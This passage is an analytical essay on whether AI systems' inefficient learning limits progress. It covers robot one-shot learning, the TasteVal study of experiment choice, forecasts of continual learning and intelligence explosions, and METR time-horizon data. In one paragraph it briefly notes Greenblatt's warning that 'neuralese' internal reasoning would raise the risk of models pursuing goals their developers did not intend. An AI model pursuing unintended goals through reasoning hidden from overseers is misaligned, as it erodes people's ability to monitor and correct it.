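Once a model has this background, it can learn a new task from very little data. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that learned in context from one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds and then succeeded in 59% of attempts, averaged over ten tasks such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. The developers also trained the model's weights on about 50 demonstrations of each task, or five minutes of data. After ten updates the success rate was 83%, whereas earlier robot models typically needed tens of thousands of updates.

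Huszár had argued that a handful of examples hardly teaches a network's weights anything, but in this case a handful was enough to teach a useful skill. However, the tasks were short and simple, and the ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist AI compares the process to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Xiaomi's model needed much more data for harder tasks such as packing a phone or refilling a printer. It averaged 75% after just under ten hours of demonstrations per task and 85% after just under 40 hours.

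So far most of this experience belongs to people, but robots have begun to learn from their own practice too. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes 96 real robots that share what they learn, a physical version of Hinton's copies. They start with a model already trained for the task. Each robot records its attempts and their outcomes, and the method uses a selection of these records to update the shared model, without further demonstrations or corrections from people. In a day, the fleet gathers as much practice as one robot would in 96 days. Le Fil Robotique's *Tsinghua, Infinigence AI et AgiBot entraînent 96 robots réels à apprendre* (2026) emphasises that the robots learn from one another's successes, and not mainly from people. Le Fil Robotique's *Trouve ce que tu ne sais pas faire* (2026) describes a separate method, FIND, that also lets robot models improve themselves by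 reinforcement learning in the real world.

Robot training still usually relies on imitation. The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder expects robots to be trained much as language models are, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning, which for robots would happen in simulators. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he treats the second stage as the main unsolved problem, and proposes building the simulators from real scenes and then moving the trained robots back into the world. If he is right, robots will do most of their practising in simulators, and what they learn will depend on how well the simulators represent friction, soft materials and other things that are hard to model.

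### Choosing better experiments

A learner that can't speed up its experiments can still run fewer of them. It learns very little from an experiment if it is already almost sure of the result, so a learner that predicts well can skip such experiments and spend the time on those whose results are uncertain.

By this standard, AI systems have become very good at choosing experiments in AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models and human experts eight open-ended problems, including choosing data for pretraining and making a model resist hostile prompts. The researcher, human or model, decided what to try and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent wrote and ran every experiment. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt:

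compute multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically take about ten hours of chip time to reach a score that took the best expert 23 hours. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only about every 15 months.

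Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by showing models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same attempt, and asking for the next score. The best models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows. More thinking may also reduce the number of experiments needed. When the researchers made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking while experiments ran, it often wrote down predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though with so few tasks this could be chance.

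A multiplier of 2.3 would cut a crop-breeding programme from seven growing seasons to three, but there are reasons to doubt that it would carry over. The TasteVal problems suit rapid trial and error, because scoring usually took less than ten minutes and a researcher could cancel an experiment at any time. A plant breeder who has chosen badly usually finds out at harvest. The models had also read an enormous amount about machine learning, which must help them predict the results of machine learning experiments, and there is much less to read about a newly discovered disease.

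The problems also had an unusually clear measure of success, which many real projects lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the difference was not statistically significant and the experts had not faced the harder version.

Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The best human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance, and then ignored improvements smaller than that. Skipping this check would matter more in slow experiments, because a false lead that wastes an hour or two on a computer can waste a year in a field trial.

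The models may also be better at answering questions than at choosing them. TasteVal supplied the problems, so it did not test how well the models choose them. None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, although none of the experts' solutions did either. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

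## How long the limits might last

A better learning method could remove the limits that come from how models learn, though it couldn't shorten a five-year drug trial. Some forecasters expect those limits to be removed within a year or two, while others think it will take decades.

### Reasons to expect an early end

The human brain shows that learning from little data is possible, which is why Forethought calls people a proof of concept. A shortage of computing power probably isn't the obstacle. Greenblatt, replying to Patel at Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), estimated that a brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and expected developers soon to use 10²⁷ to train a single model, more than 3,000 times as many. He wrote that if a model could learn as efficiently as the best people with as little computing as the brain, developers already had enough computing power to make it vastly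 superhuman.

But knowing that something is possible doesn't show how long it will take. People watched birds fly for thousands of years before they built an aeroplane. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that the brain shows efficient learning is possible, but commented at Dwarkesh Podcast that matching the brain "may require $100T of R&D".

Developers also had little reason to look for efficient methods while text was easy to get. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes them as caring mostly about how fast a model learns within a session, which has clearly improved. If they had neglected efficient training only because they didn't need it, they could make progress quickly once they needed it.

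AI companies' spending suggests that getting models to learn on the job isn't so easy. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that the companies were paying for practice environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argued that this would be a waste of money if they expected models to pick up such skills at work before long. He accepted that it makes sense to teach very common skills once, in training. But most jobs also require skills that matter in only one workplace. He had met a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only resembles one. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued that another laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training run, whereas a new employee would learn the task on the job.

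Another argument is that researchers already know the missing parts. Knoche lists world models, replay of old experience, synthetic data and ways to move what a model learns in context into its weights, and thinks that what remains is mostly combining them and making them larger. The Transformer came about in a similar way. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because many had already recognised the value of attention, its central mechanism. Patel also counts about two years between GPT-4 and o1, although the idea behind o1, training a model on problems with checkable answers, looks simple in hindsight.

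Two years is encouraging, but both examples are ideas that worked. Nobody can tell in advance whether a list of parts is complete. SDPO seemed to provide one of the parts on Knoche's list until other researchers tested it on new programming problems.

The most recent argument is that AI systems now do part of the research. Patel cites METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-scoped tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic estimated that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

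These systems have settled hundreds of open problems in mathematics and solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research suits them too, because researchers in both fields can make progress by persistently trying combinations of known ideas, as long as they can check the results. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he suggests that researchers could check a system's learning ability by measuring how fast it masters a video game it has never seen.

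Cindy Wu argues that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that a system can't satisfy by a shortcut. The ARC-AGI-3 games are some evidence for this. They were carefully designed to measure fast learning, and the best models now score nearly 100% on them, yet those models still can't learn an editor's job as a person does. Lambert doubts that faster research will be enough. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that models will become superhuman engineers within a few years, which will make experiments far easier but "will not make our models dramatically different in nature".

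### Forethought's four routes

Forethought expects models to reach human sample efficiency during a software intelligence explosion, a period of accelerating progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. It describes four routes and thinks some combination will work.

Better training algorithms would let a model learn efficiently from scratch. Forethought is unsure how much an explosion would improve them. It might compress many years of progress into one, but it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved in past years.

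Forethought is more confident about in-context learning, which is already far more sample-efficient than training. The main obstacle is memory. Dwarkesh Podcast works out the cost for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, which stores about 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. In pretraining, the same model had to fit what it learned from 15 trillion tokens into its weights:

70 billion weights × 16 bits / 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token

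The context holds about 35 million times as much data per token as the model's weights do. This helps explain why a model can use one sentence in its context so well, but it also means that a memory of a million tokens would take up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights.

Newer designs store context more compactly. Forethought thinks that in-context learning will also need "neuralese", in which a model builds up internal representations as it works instead of writing its thoughts in words. An assistant might then form a new concept for the way one client negotiates and use it without rereading months of emails. Greenblatt also finds this route plausible, but warns that it would greatly increase the risk that models pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

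Synthetic data is the third route. A system that can turn one day's work into a thousand useful exercises needs less real experience to learn a job, which is the kind of sample efficiency that matters here. Patel calls a version of this "dreaming". At the end of a session, a model would build practice environments that resemble what it had just encountered at work, then train its weights in them. He considers this speculative because an office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

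If all of these fail, AI companies could have large numbers of automated researchers look for a fundamentally different way to build learning systems. This route is the hardest to assess because nobody can predict what the researchers would find. They could also discard the right idea if they relied on small experiments, because some techniques work well only in large models.

All four forecasts assume that AI systems have already become very good at AI research. Forethought thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay that, especially if models keep generalising poorly from reinforcement learning. Its argument is therefore mainly about what happens once an explosion starts, and gives much less reason to expect one soon.

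### Reasons to expect them to last

Patel wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that it wasn't clear that training had become much more sample-efficient in recent years. Open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones, and he took this as a sign that data was responsible for most progress. Rivals can get good training data by putting questions to a leading company's model, but they can't copy its training techniques that way. The short lag is weak evidence, though, because techniques spread too. Patel himself had suggested the previous December that companies might keep up with one another by hiring each other's staff, hearing rumours and working out how rival products were made.

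The missing record may also mean only that nobody tried very hard before the recent five- to thirteenfold gains with small models. Even so, there is no established trend to extrapolate.

For Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, measured how much past progress in pretraining came from data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they gathered a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. They trained small models on different combinations of recipes and text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Using the newest text instead of the oldest cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while using the newest recipe instead of the oldest cut it by a factor of 3.7.

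The result may not hold for large models. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training data matters more for them. Many newer design changes were also meant to make very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models can't detect. But others have reached similar conclusions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and that a few changes that help only at large scale may account for much of the rest. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a post that presents an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, predicts that new data will run out between 2028 and 2031 and that progress will then slow.

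Better data doesn't make a model a better learner, any more than a good textbook makes a student cleverer. If most progress came from better data, researchers have less experience of improving how models learn than the overall pace suggests. However, Greenblatt points out that automated researchers could find better data by training models on different selections and comparing the results. This must have a limit, though, since most of the collections Patel and Han tested were selections from the same archive of web pages.

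In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Yarrow Bouchard argues that the limits will last because of unsolved research problems, including weak generalisation and learning from video, which has resisted years of work. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also said in a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models generalise "dramatically worse than people", and called this very fundamental. Bouchard adds that more computing can't make up for weak generalisation. Ord calculates that scaling up reinforcement learning by as much again as developers already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

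That calculation assumes the methods won't improve, which is the point in dispute. Some of Bouchard's other evidence is now outdated. In November 2025 Bouchard wrote that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and within a year models were solving famous open problems. Dreamer 4 had also learned a good deal about Minecraft from video, though this falls well short of learning from video in general. The age of an unsolved problem alone doesn't tell us whether solving it will take months or decades.

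### What people have predicted

Patel has moved his forecasts both earlier and later. In June 2025 he gave a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. His test was whether an AI video editor would understand his preferences and audience after six months as well as a human editor would. He saw no obvious way to add this ability to existing models, but seven years seemed a long time to him, since OpenAI had only just released GPT-1 seven years earlier. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied that the 50% date should be the end of 2028, because AI systems would by then be speeding up the research.

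In December 2025 Patel estimated that human-level continual learning would take another 5 to 10 years. He found it "super implausible" that automated researchers could solve the problem while they lacked learning abilities that children have. A reader answered that automated researchers wouldn't need those abilities if they could speed up ordinary research. The reader suggested that if they took over the programming and helped to analyse experiments, the remaining 5 to 15 years of work might take only 1 to 3.

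By 13 November 2026 Patel largely agreed. He now expected superintelligence, meaning AI systems at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He had changed his mind because of the progress in mathematics and what it implied for AI research. He hadn't seen models start to learn on the job. Eleven days later he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor".

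Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, gave a longer estimate in October 2025. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes him as saying that AI agents couldn't yet replace an employee or intern because they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't operate a computer properly and didn't remember what people told them. Karpathy thought it would take "about a decade" to fix all this. His estimate covers more than learning, so he may have expected continual learning sooner.

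Byrnes and Bouchard both think current methods lack something fundamental, but they draw very different conclusions. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes predicts that superintelligence will come from a brain-like kind of AI, not from larger language models. He guessed in 2025 that about one consumer gaming chip might be enough to train such a system and run it at a human level. On this view, the limits could disappear quite suddenly once somebody finds the algorithm. In 2026 he still thought the brain was far more sample-efficient than existing networks, though he said his low estimate of the hardware needed rested mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does.

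Bouchard concludes that general AI is far off because nobody knows how to supply what is missing, and in late November 2025 put the chance of general AI before the end of 2034 at well under 1 in 5,000. But Bouchard also writes that we have no idea when researchers will solve the problem of learning from video. If we have no idea when they will solve it, we can't be nearly certain that it will take them more than nine years.

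People at the leading laboratories have generally been more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts Sutskever's view with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's more hopeful view of continual learning in August 2025. Douglas went further in a podcast quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026), predicting that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way in 2026". With less than a month of 2026 left, developers still normally release models whose weights don't change. People at these laboratories know about unpublished research, but their companies also benefit when investors expect rapid progress. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thought that continued scaling, without any special method, would produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning.

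The latest forecasts come from a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), they disagree mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI systems more competent than any human expert.

| Date | Person | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Patel | Even odds that AI learns on the job like a person by 2032 |
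| October 2025 | Karpathy | About a decade to fix the faults of AI agents |
| November 2025 | Bouchard | Under 1 in 5,000 for general AI before the end of 2034 |
| December 2025 | Patel | Human-level continual learning in another 5 to 10 years |
| By February 2026 | Douglas | A satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026 |
| November 2026 | Patel | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Over 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 |
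| November 2026 | Erdil | About 20% for the same; full automation by 2040 as his median |

The forecasts don't all concern the same event. General AI and full automation require more than efficient learning, and a system could become very capable while still learning inefficiently.

### How much depends on the rate

Suppose that people learn a thousand times as much from an interaction as models do, and that researchers steadily narrow the gap. Ten halvings are enough to close it, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. At one halving a year this takes ten years, and at one a quarter it takes two and a half. In general,

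time = log₂(gap) × time per halving

| Yearly improvement | 10-fold gap | 100-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | Millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (one halving a quarter) | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years | 13 years |
| 2 times (one halving a year) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.57 times | 5.1 years | 10 years | 15 years | 31 years |
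| 1.24 times | 11 years | 21 years | 32 years | 64 years |

The wide range in Patel's estimate of the gap matters less than how fast the gap closes. At a constant halving time, a millionfold gap takes only twice as long to close as a thousandfold one. The halving time could also change. If the first three halvings took a year each, and automated research then cut the halving time to three months, the ten halvings needed to close a thousandfold gap would take 4.75 years.

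Three of the rates in the table come from studies of pretraining and describe how much less computing a model needs each year to reach a given score. Patel and Han found that newer recipes alone improved this efficiency 1.24-fold a year, and newer recipes and text together 1.57-fold. Anson Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated threefold a year, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 64. A developer could reduce the computing needed by using better text, or even more text and a smaller model, without making the model learn more from each example.

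The fastest rates of improvement are for abilities other than learning from interaction. METR measures the length of the programming tasks that models can complete half the time, where length is how long a task takes a person. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of this length at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In November 2026, METR put it at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model may complete longer tasks because it learns better while working, but also because it knew more at the start or makes fewer mistakes. The efficiency with which models choose experiments in TasteVal has also doubled about every three months, but choosing experiments is only one part of learning from the world.

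The best measure would be the number of examples a system needs to learn a lasting skill, tested the same way every year. BabyLM comes close for language, but its 2025 round brought little progress. The rise from Kim and colleagues' fivefold gain in 2025 to Mandal and colleagues' thirteenfold gain in 2026 would mean that the data needed halved about 1.3 times in a year, but the two experiments used different amounts of text, so they can't establish a trend. Progress in learning within a session was much faster in 2026, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores show. There are no comparable measurements over time for skills that a model learns at work and keeps, so nobody can say which row of the table applies to them.

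### Why the limits may end at different times

Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3 demonstrated it in 2020. He expects companies to release early, flawed versions, and competitors to copy and improve them.

A narrow form of learning from interaction is already in use. Cursor, a program for writing code, suggests edits to its users and updates its model based on which ones they accept. It handles more than 400 million requests a day, all of which help train the model for the same task. Patel notes that nobody has done this for lessons specific to each user, because a single session doesn't provide enough data for current training methods. Copies of a model may therefore learn what thousands of customers have in common long before each copy can learn what is particular to its own customer.

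The limits should also end sooner for work that a model can practise over and over, which Patel calls "grindable". A thousand copies of a model can each try to add the same missing feature to a program, starting from identical conditions. It is easy to check whether an Amazon order went through, but the copies can't all practise buying the same item, because Amazon would detect and block them. Patel thinks this is one reason models learned to use websites more slowly than to program. Developers get round the problem by building imitation websites, which takes a lot of work now but should become easy as models get better at programming.

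Even within programming, progress is uneven. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will succeed half the time at some programming tasks that would take a person years or decades. The prediction covers only tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. At a 90% success rate, the predicted task length is only hours or days.

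Nobody can build an equivalent of the imitation website for starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. No one can rerun a campaign with a different speech to see what made the difference. Patel expects progress in such work to depend on models that learn from scarce experience, and he describes how this might begin by the end of 2027. An AI would work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or down. After a thumbs up, the developer would train the base model on what the AI had learned. Each round would make the model competent at tasks slightly further from those it had trained on.

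Erdil also forecasts that the change will take many years. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI systems will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. His median date for the automation of all work is 13 years later.

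## What the limits do to forecasts of AI progress

Inefficient learning slows some parts of AI progress much more than others, so its effect on a forecast depends on which parts the forecast covers. Forethought expects progress to come in three phases. First, companies keep scaling up current methods until AI systems match people at AI research. Next, a software intelligence explosion happens inside a data centre. Finally, AI spreads through the economy and learns thousands of specific jobs.

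### What the limits slow in each phase

Forethought thinks a long delay is most likely in the first phase, although it gives no figure. Good text is already scarce enough to reduce what companies gain from larger pretraining runs. Models can learn programming from a huge stock of code, but hardly anyone has recorded how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. If reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice environments for most parts of the job.

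The phase ends at what Forethought calls AI-human parity, when a company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. AI systems could reach parity while still needing far more data than a person to learn something new, because they would be faster, more numerous and able to draw on wider knowledge. Forethought guesses that people and AI systems together would then supply about ten times as much research labour as people alone. If half of research progress depends on labour and half on computing, software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5 ≈ 3.2). The overall pace of AI progress would only about double, because part of it comes from adding chips.

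A reader of Forethought's essay saw a good chance that an explosion in AI progress would be difficult or impossible until AI systems learned roughly as efficiently as people. Research methods keep changing, so a researcher with good judgement must keep learning from the few examples that each new method provides. Forethought expects people to keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce, and thinks AI systems without human help could manage with constant checking and very long thinking. The TasteVal results support Forethought's view, because models that learn inefficiently in training still chose experiments more efficiently than the best human expert. But the models had read a great deal about the field in which they were tested.

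| Phase | What the limits slow | Forethought's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Learning research skills that few people have recorded | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | Mastering new techniques and making better training data | Less than twice as long |
| Spread through the economy | Learning the details of each job | Most work in competitive industries automated within a year of the explosion |

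### The paradigm tax and the human-quality ceiling

Today's models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, there will be no existing writing about it to learn from. Forethought calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax". A system might match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them when working with techniques it invented itself.

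The system could write a paper about its invention and add it to the next model's training data. A good human researcher could learn the technique from that paper, but a model learns very little from training on one paper, as Zweiger and colleagues found with single passages. To teach the new technique properly, the system would have to write many varied examples, and models often learn less from synthetic text than from human writing. A company could also put the paper in the model's context, if in-context learning became good enough for a whole research project. Or it could avoid unfamiliar techniques, at the risk of missing the best ones.

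Forethought expects the tax to disappear once training becomes about as efficient as human learning. AI systems should then be much better than people at mastering new techniques, since thousands of copies could practise at once and no person would already have years of experience.

The other cause of delay is data quality. Developers have improved their data mainly by bringing it closer to the best human work, removing bad web pages and paying experts for good examples. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once an AI model is better than the experts, their examples can't teach it much. Forethought calls this level the "human-quality ceiling".

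Above the ceiling, a system has to produce better examples than any it has seen. It might think about a problem for a very long time, then train its successor to reach the same answer quickly. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, learned from its own searches in a similar way. This method takes computing power, which is scarce during an explosion. Forethought doesn't expect progress to stop at the ceiling, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Experts already give models problems that the experts can't solve but whose answers they can check.

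### Whether progress would still accelerate

Forethought argues that both handicaps would slow every step, but progress would still accelerate. Suppose that in an intelligence explosion, AI would take four months to go from human-level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If each step takes 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half. The total rises from 5 months to 7.5, but the second step still takes a quarter as long as the first.

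The conclusion follows if the handicap is the same at every step. If it grows, the result depends on how strongly progress would otherwise accelerate. The table below assumes that, without the handicap, each step would take 10% less time than the one before.

| Step | No handicap | Every step takes 50% longer | Handicap grows by 20% a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 months | 6.0 months | 4.8 months |
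| 2 | 3.6 months | 5.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 3 | 3.2 months | 4.9 months | 5.6 months |
| 4 | 2.9 months | 4.4 months | 6.0 months |

If each step takes 90% as long as the one before, a handicap that grows by just over 11% a step is enough to cancel the acceleration (1/0.9 ≈ 1.11). In Forethought's example, the second step takes a quarter as long as the first, so the handicap would have to grow fourfold.

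The paradigm tax would probably grow at first. The first technique an AI system invents will work alongside dozens that people have described at length. By the tenth, most of what a researcher needs to know may be missing from human writing. Once nearly all of it is missing, the tax can't keep growing for this reason, so Forethought may well be right that the tax slows progress only once. But the slowdown could last for several steps, and an observer might mistake it for the end of the explosion.

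The ceiling might instead speed up progress. Forethought considers the possibility that data gradually becomes harder to improve as it approaches the best human work. Past progress would then already reflect this growing difficulty, and progress would accelerate more than the trend suggests once the difficulty stopped growing. Forethought thinks a single drop in speed is more likely, because creating new knowledge is quite different from collecting what people already know.

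Forethought would be surprised if the two handicaps made an explosion take more than twice as long. This is a judgement, and it requires both effects to be fairly small. If they were equal and multiplied together, each could make every step take at most about 41% longer before the total time doubled. There is some evidence that the ceiling's effect is small, since developers have relied more and more on expert data in programming and progress there has sped up. The paradigm tax is harder to judge because no AI system has yet replaced the Transformer. But even if the handicaps made a five-month explosion take four times as long, it would take 20 months, which is still very fast.

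### Progress that waits for deployment

Reed thinks the second phase wouldn't produce broad superintelligence. He thinks AI systems need real work to practise on and to measure their success accurately, so they could become superhuman at most jobs only after companies had deployed them throughout the economy. A forecaster who agrees should pay less attention to what happens inside AI companies and more to how quickly other businesses adopt AI and share what it learns. Reed also infers that the owners of data have more bargaining power than they realise, and that AI companies might take over industries one at a time to get the experience they need.

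Forethought also expects AI systems to need workplace data in the third phase, so the disagreement with it is narrower than it looks. But Forethought expects the systems to have an efficient learning algorithm by then, so a few months of recordings would be enough for most common jobs. Reed does not estimate how long deployment would take.

Forethought describes one way firms could cause delays by refusing to sell their data. Suppose three sandwich companies each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profit rises to $9, or $3 each. If only two sell, the profit is $5, but the third company has something scarce and can take $4 of that profit. Each company would prefer to be the one that holds out, and if more than one does, the deal may collapse even though everyone would gain from it. Forethought isn't sure how realistic the example is, and expects competition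 to overcome most refusals anyway.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected AI to improve mainly through deployment, a process he called a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". He relayed a suggestion from the AI researcher Beren Millidge that copies of a model might do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model, which would train on all of it in batches. Like the copies Hinton describes, these would pool their knowledge, but through a separate round of training instead of a constant exchange of weight changes.

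Patel expected the gains to be gradual and each extra copy to add less than the one before. The first 1,000 AI consultants might each learn a great deal, but he doubted the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. If total learning grew with the square root of the number of copies, a thousand times as many copies would learn only about 32 times as much.

One reader replied that tens of thousands of copies could together learn a new job faster than a person, even if they needed 1,000 times as much data. The copies could collect the data, notice which skills they lacked and build environments to practice them in. The reader excluded skills such as winning a war, where extra copies don't help. Patel has since forecast much earlier dates, for other reasons.

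### Why inefficient training still pays

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel explains why AI companies can make a lot of money from models that learn badly. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer would never be worth training. Such a person would spend most of a lifetime reading, and could then work on only one project at a time. A model can do the reading in one training run and use what it learned in billions of sessions:

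cost per use = cost of training / number of uses + cost of running the model

Suppose a company spends $10 million on experts and computing to teach a model to check a common type of contract, and the model then saves $10 per contract after running costs. The training pays for itself after a million contracts, and after a billion it has cost one cent per contract.

Suppose one laboratory wants a model to recognise cells on slides prepared in its own way, and would use it 5,000 times before its methods change. The same training would then cost $2,000 per use. Hiring an employee who earns $2,000 a week and learns the task in a week would be a far better investment.

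Inefficient training therefore leaves out work in which each lesson is used only a few times. Some of this work is rare, such as negotiating an unusual merger. Some is particular to one workplace, and some changes before the lessons have been used enough to justify the training. A price list may come up a million times in a year, but if it changes every week, a model that takes three months to learn it will always be out of date. A notes file can often solve that problem, but it is less help with judgement that nobody can write down.

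How much of the economy this covers depends on how predictable the jobs are. Patel points out that some jobs were predictable enough for machines to take over long before modern AI, while others involve unfamiliar problems every day. He puts software engineering in the second group, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in June 2026, partly because AI makes their work more valuable.

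The $10 million can also fall, because AI systems that write better programs can build practice environments more cheaply. That makes more skills worth teaching, even if models learn no more from each attempt.

### What happened in 2026

AI systems improved very quickly in 2026 despite these limits. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured the time horizon of public models, which is the length of task they complete half the time. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, with the later figure measured on a new and harder set of tasks. The time horizon doubled about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year.

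Early in the year, the post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were already growing about tenfold a year. It predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets. Growth had not slowed by November.

However, one January forecast was close to November's 27 hours, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of 2026. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already seemed much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours.

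OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reported progress in the company's own research, estimating that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success varied widely by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at about 75% of tasks that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day on the agents.

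METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were improving twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide range for this estimate, roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors.

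Together, these results are strong evidence that inefficient learning hasn't stopped the first phase. AI research may be common work in Patel's sense, because a company can use the same programming skills in thousands of experiments, which makes them worth teaching even if the teaching is inefficient.

### What the tests leave unmeasured

Time horizons provide little evidence of how well a model learns at work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, so that people and models start with the same information. A two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours, though someone who knew the project might need much less time. A model could therefore have a 27-hour horizon and still learn nothing from one task that would help it with the next.

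METR's standard tasks are also mostly about software, and a program can score them. Agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. In November, METR added some tasks that require more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

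Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's results with what OpenAI and Google report about their own work. His figures imply that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. An estimate based on METR's tests gives task lengths 33 and 41 times as long for the same models, and the AI 2027 scenario implies lengths more than 110 times as long.

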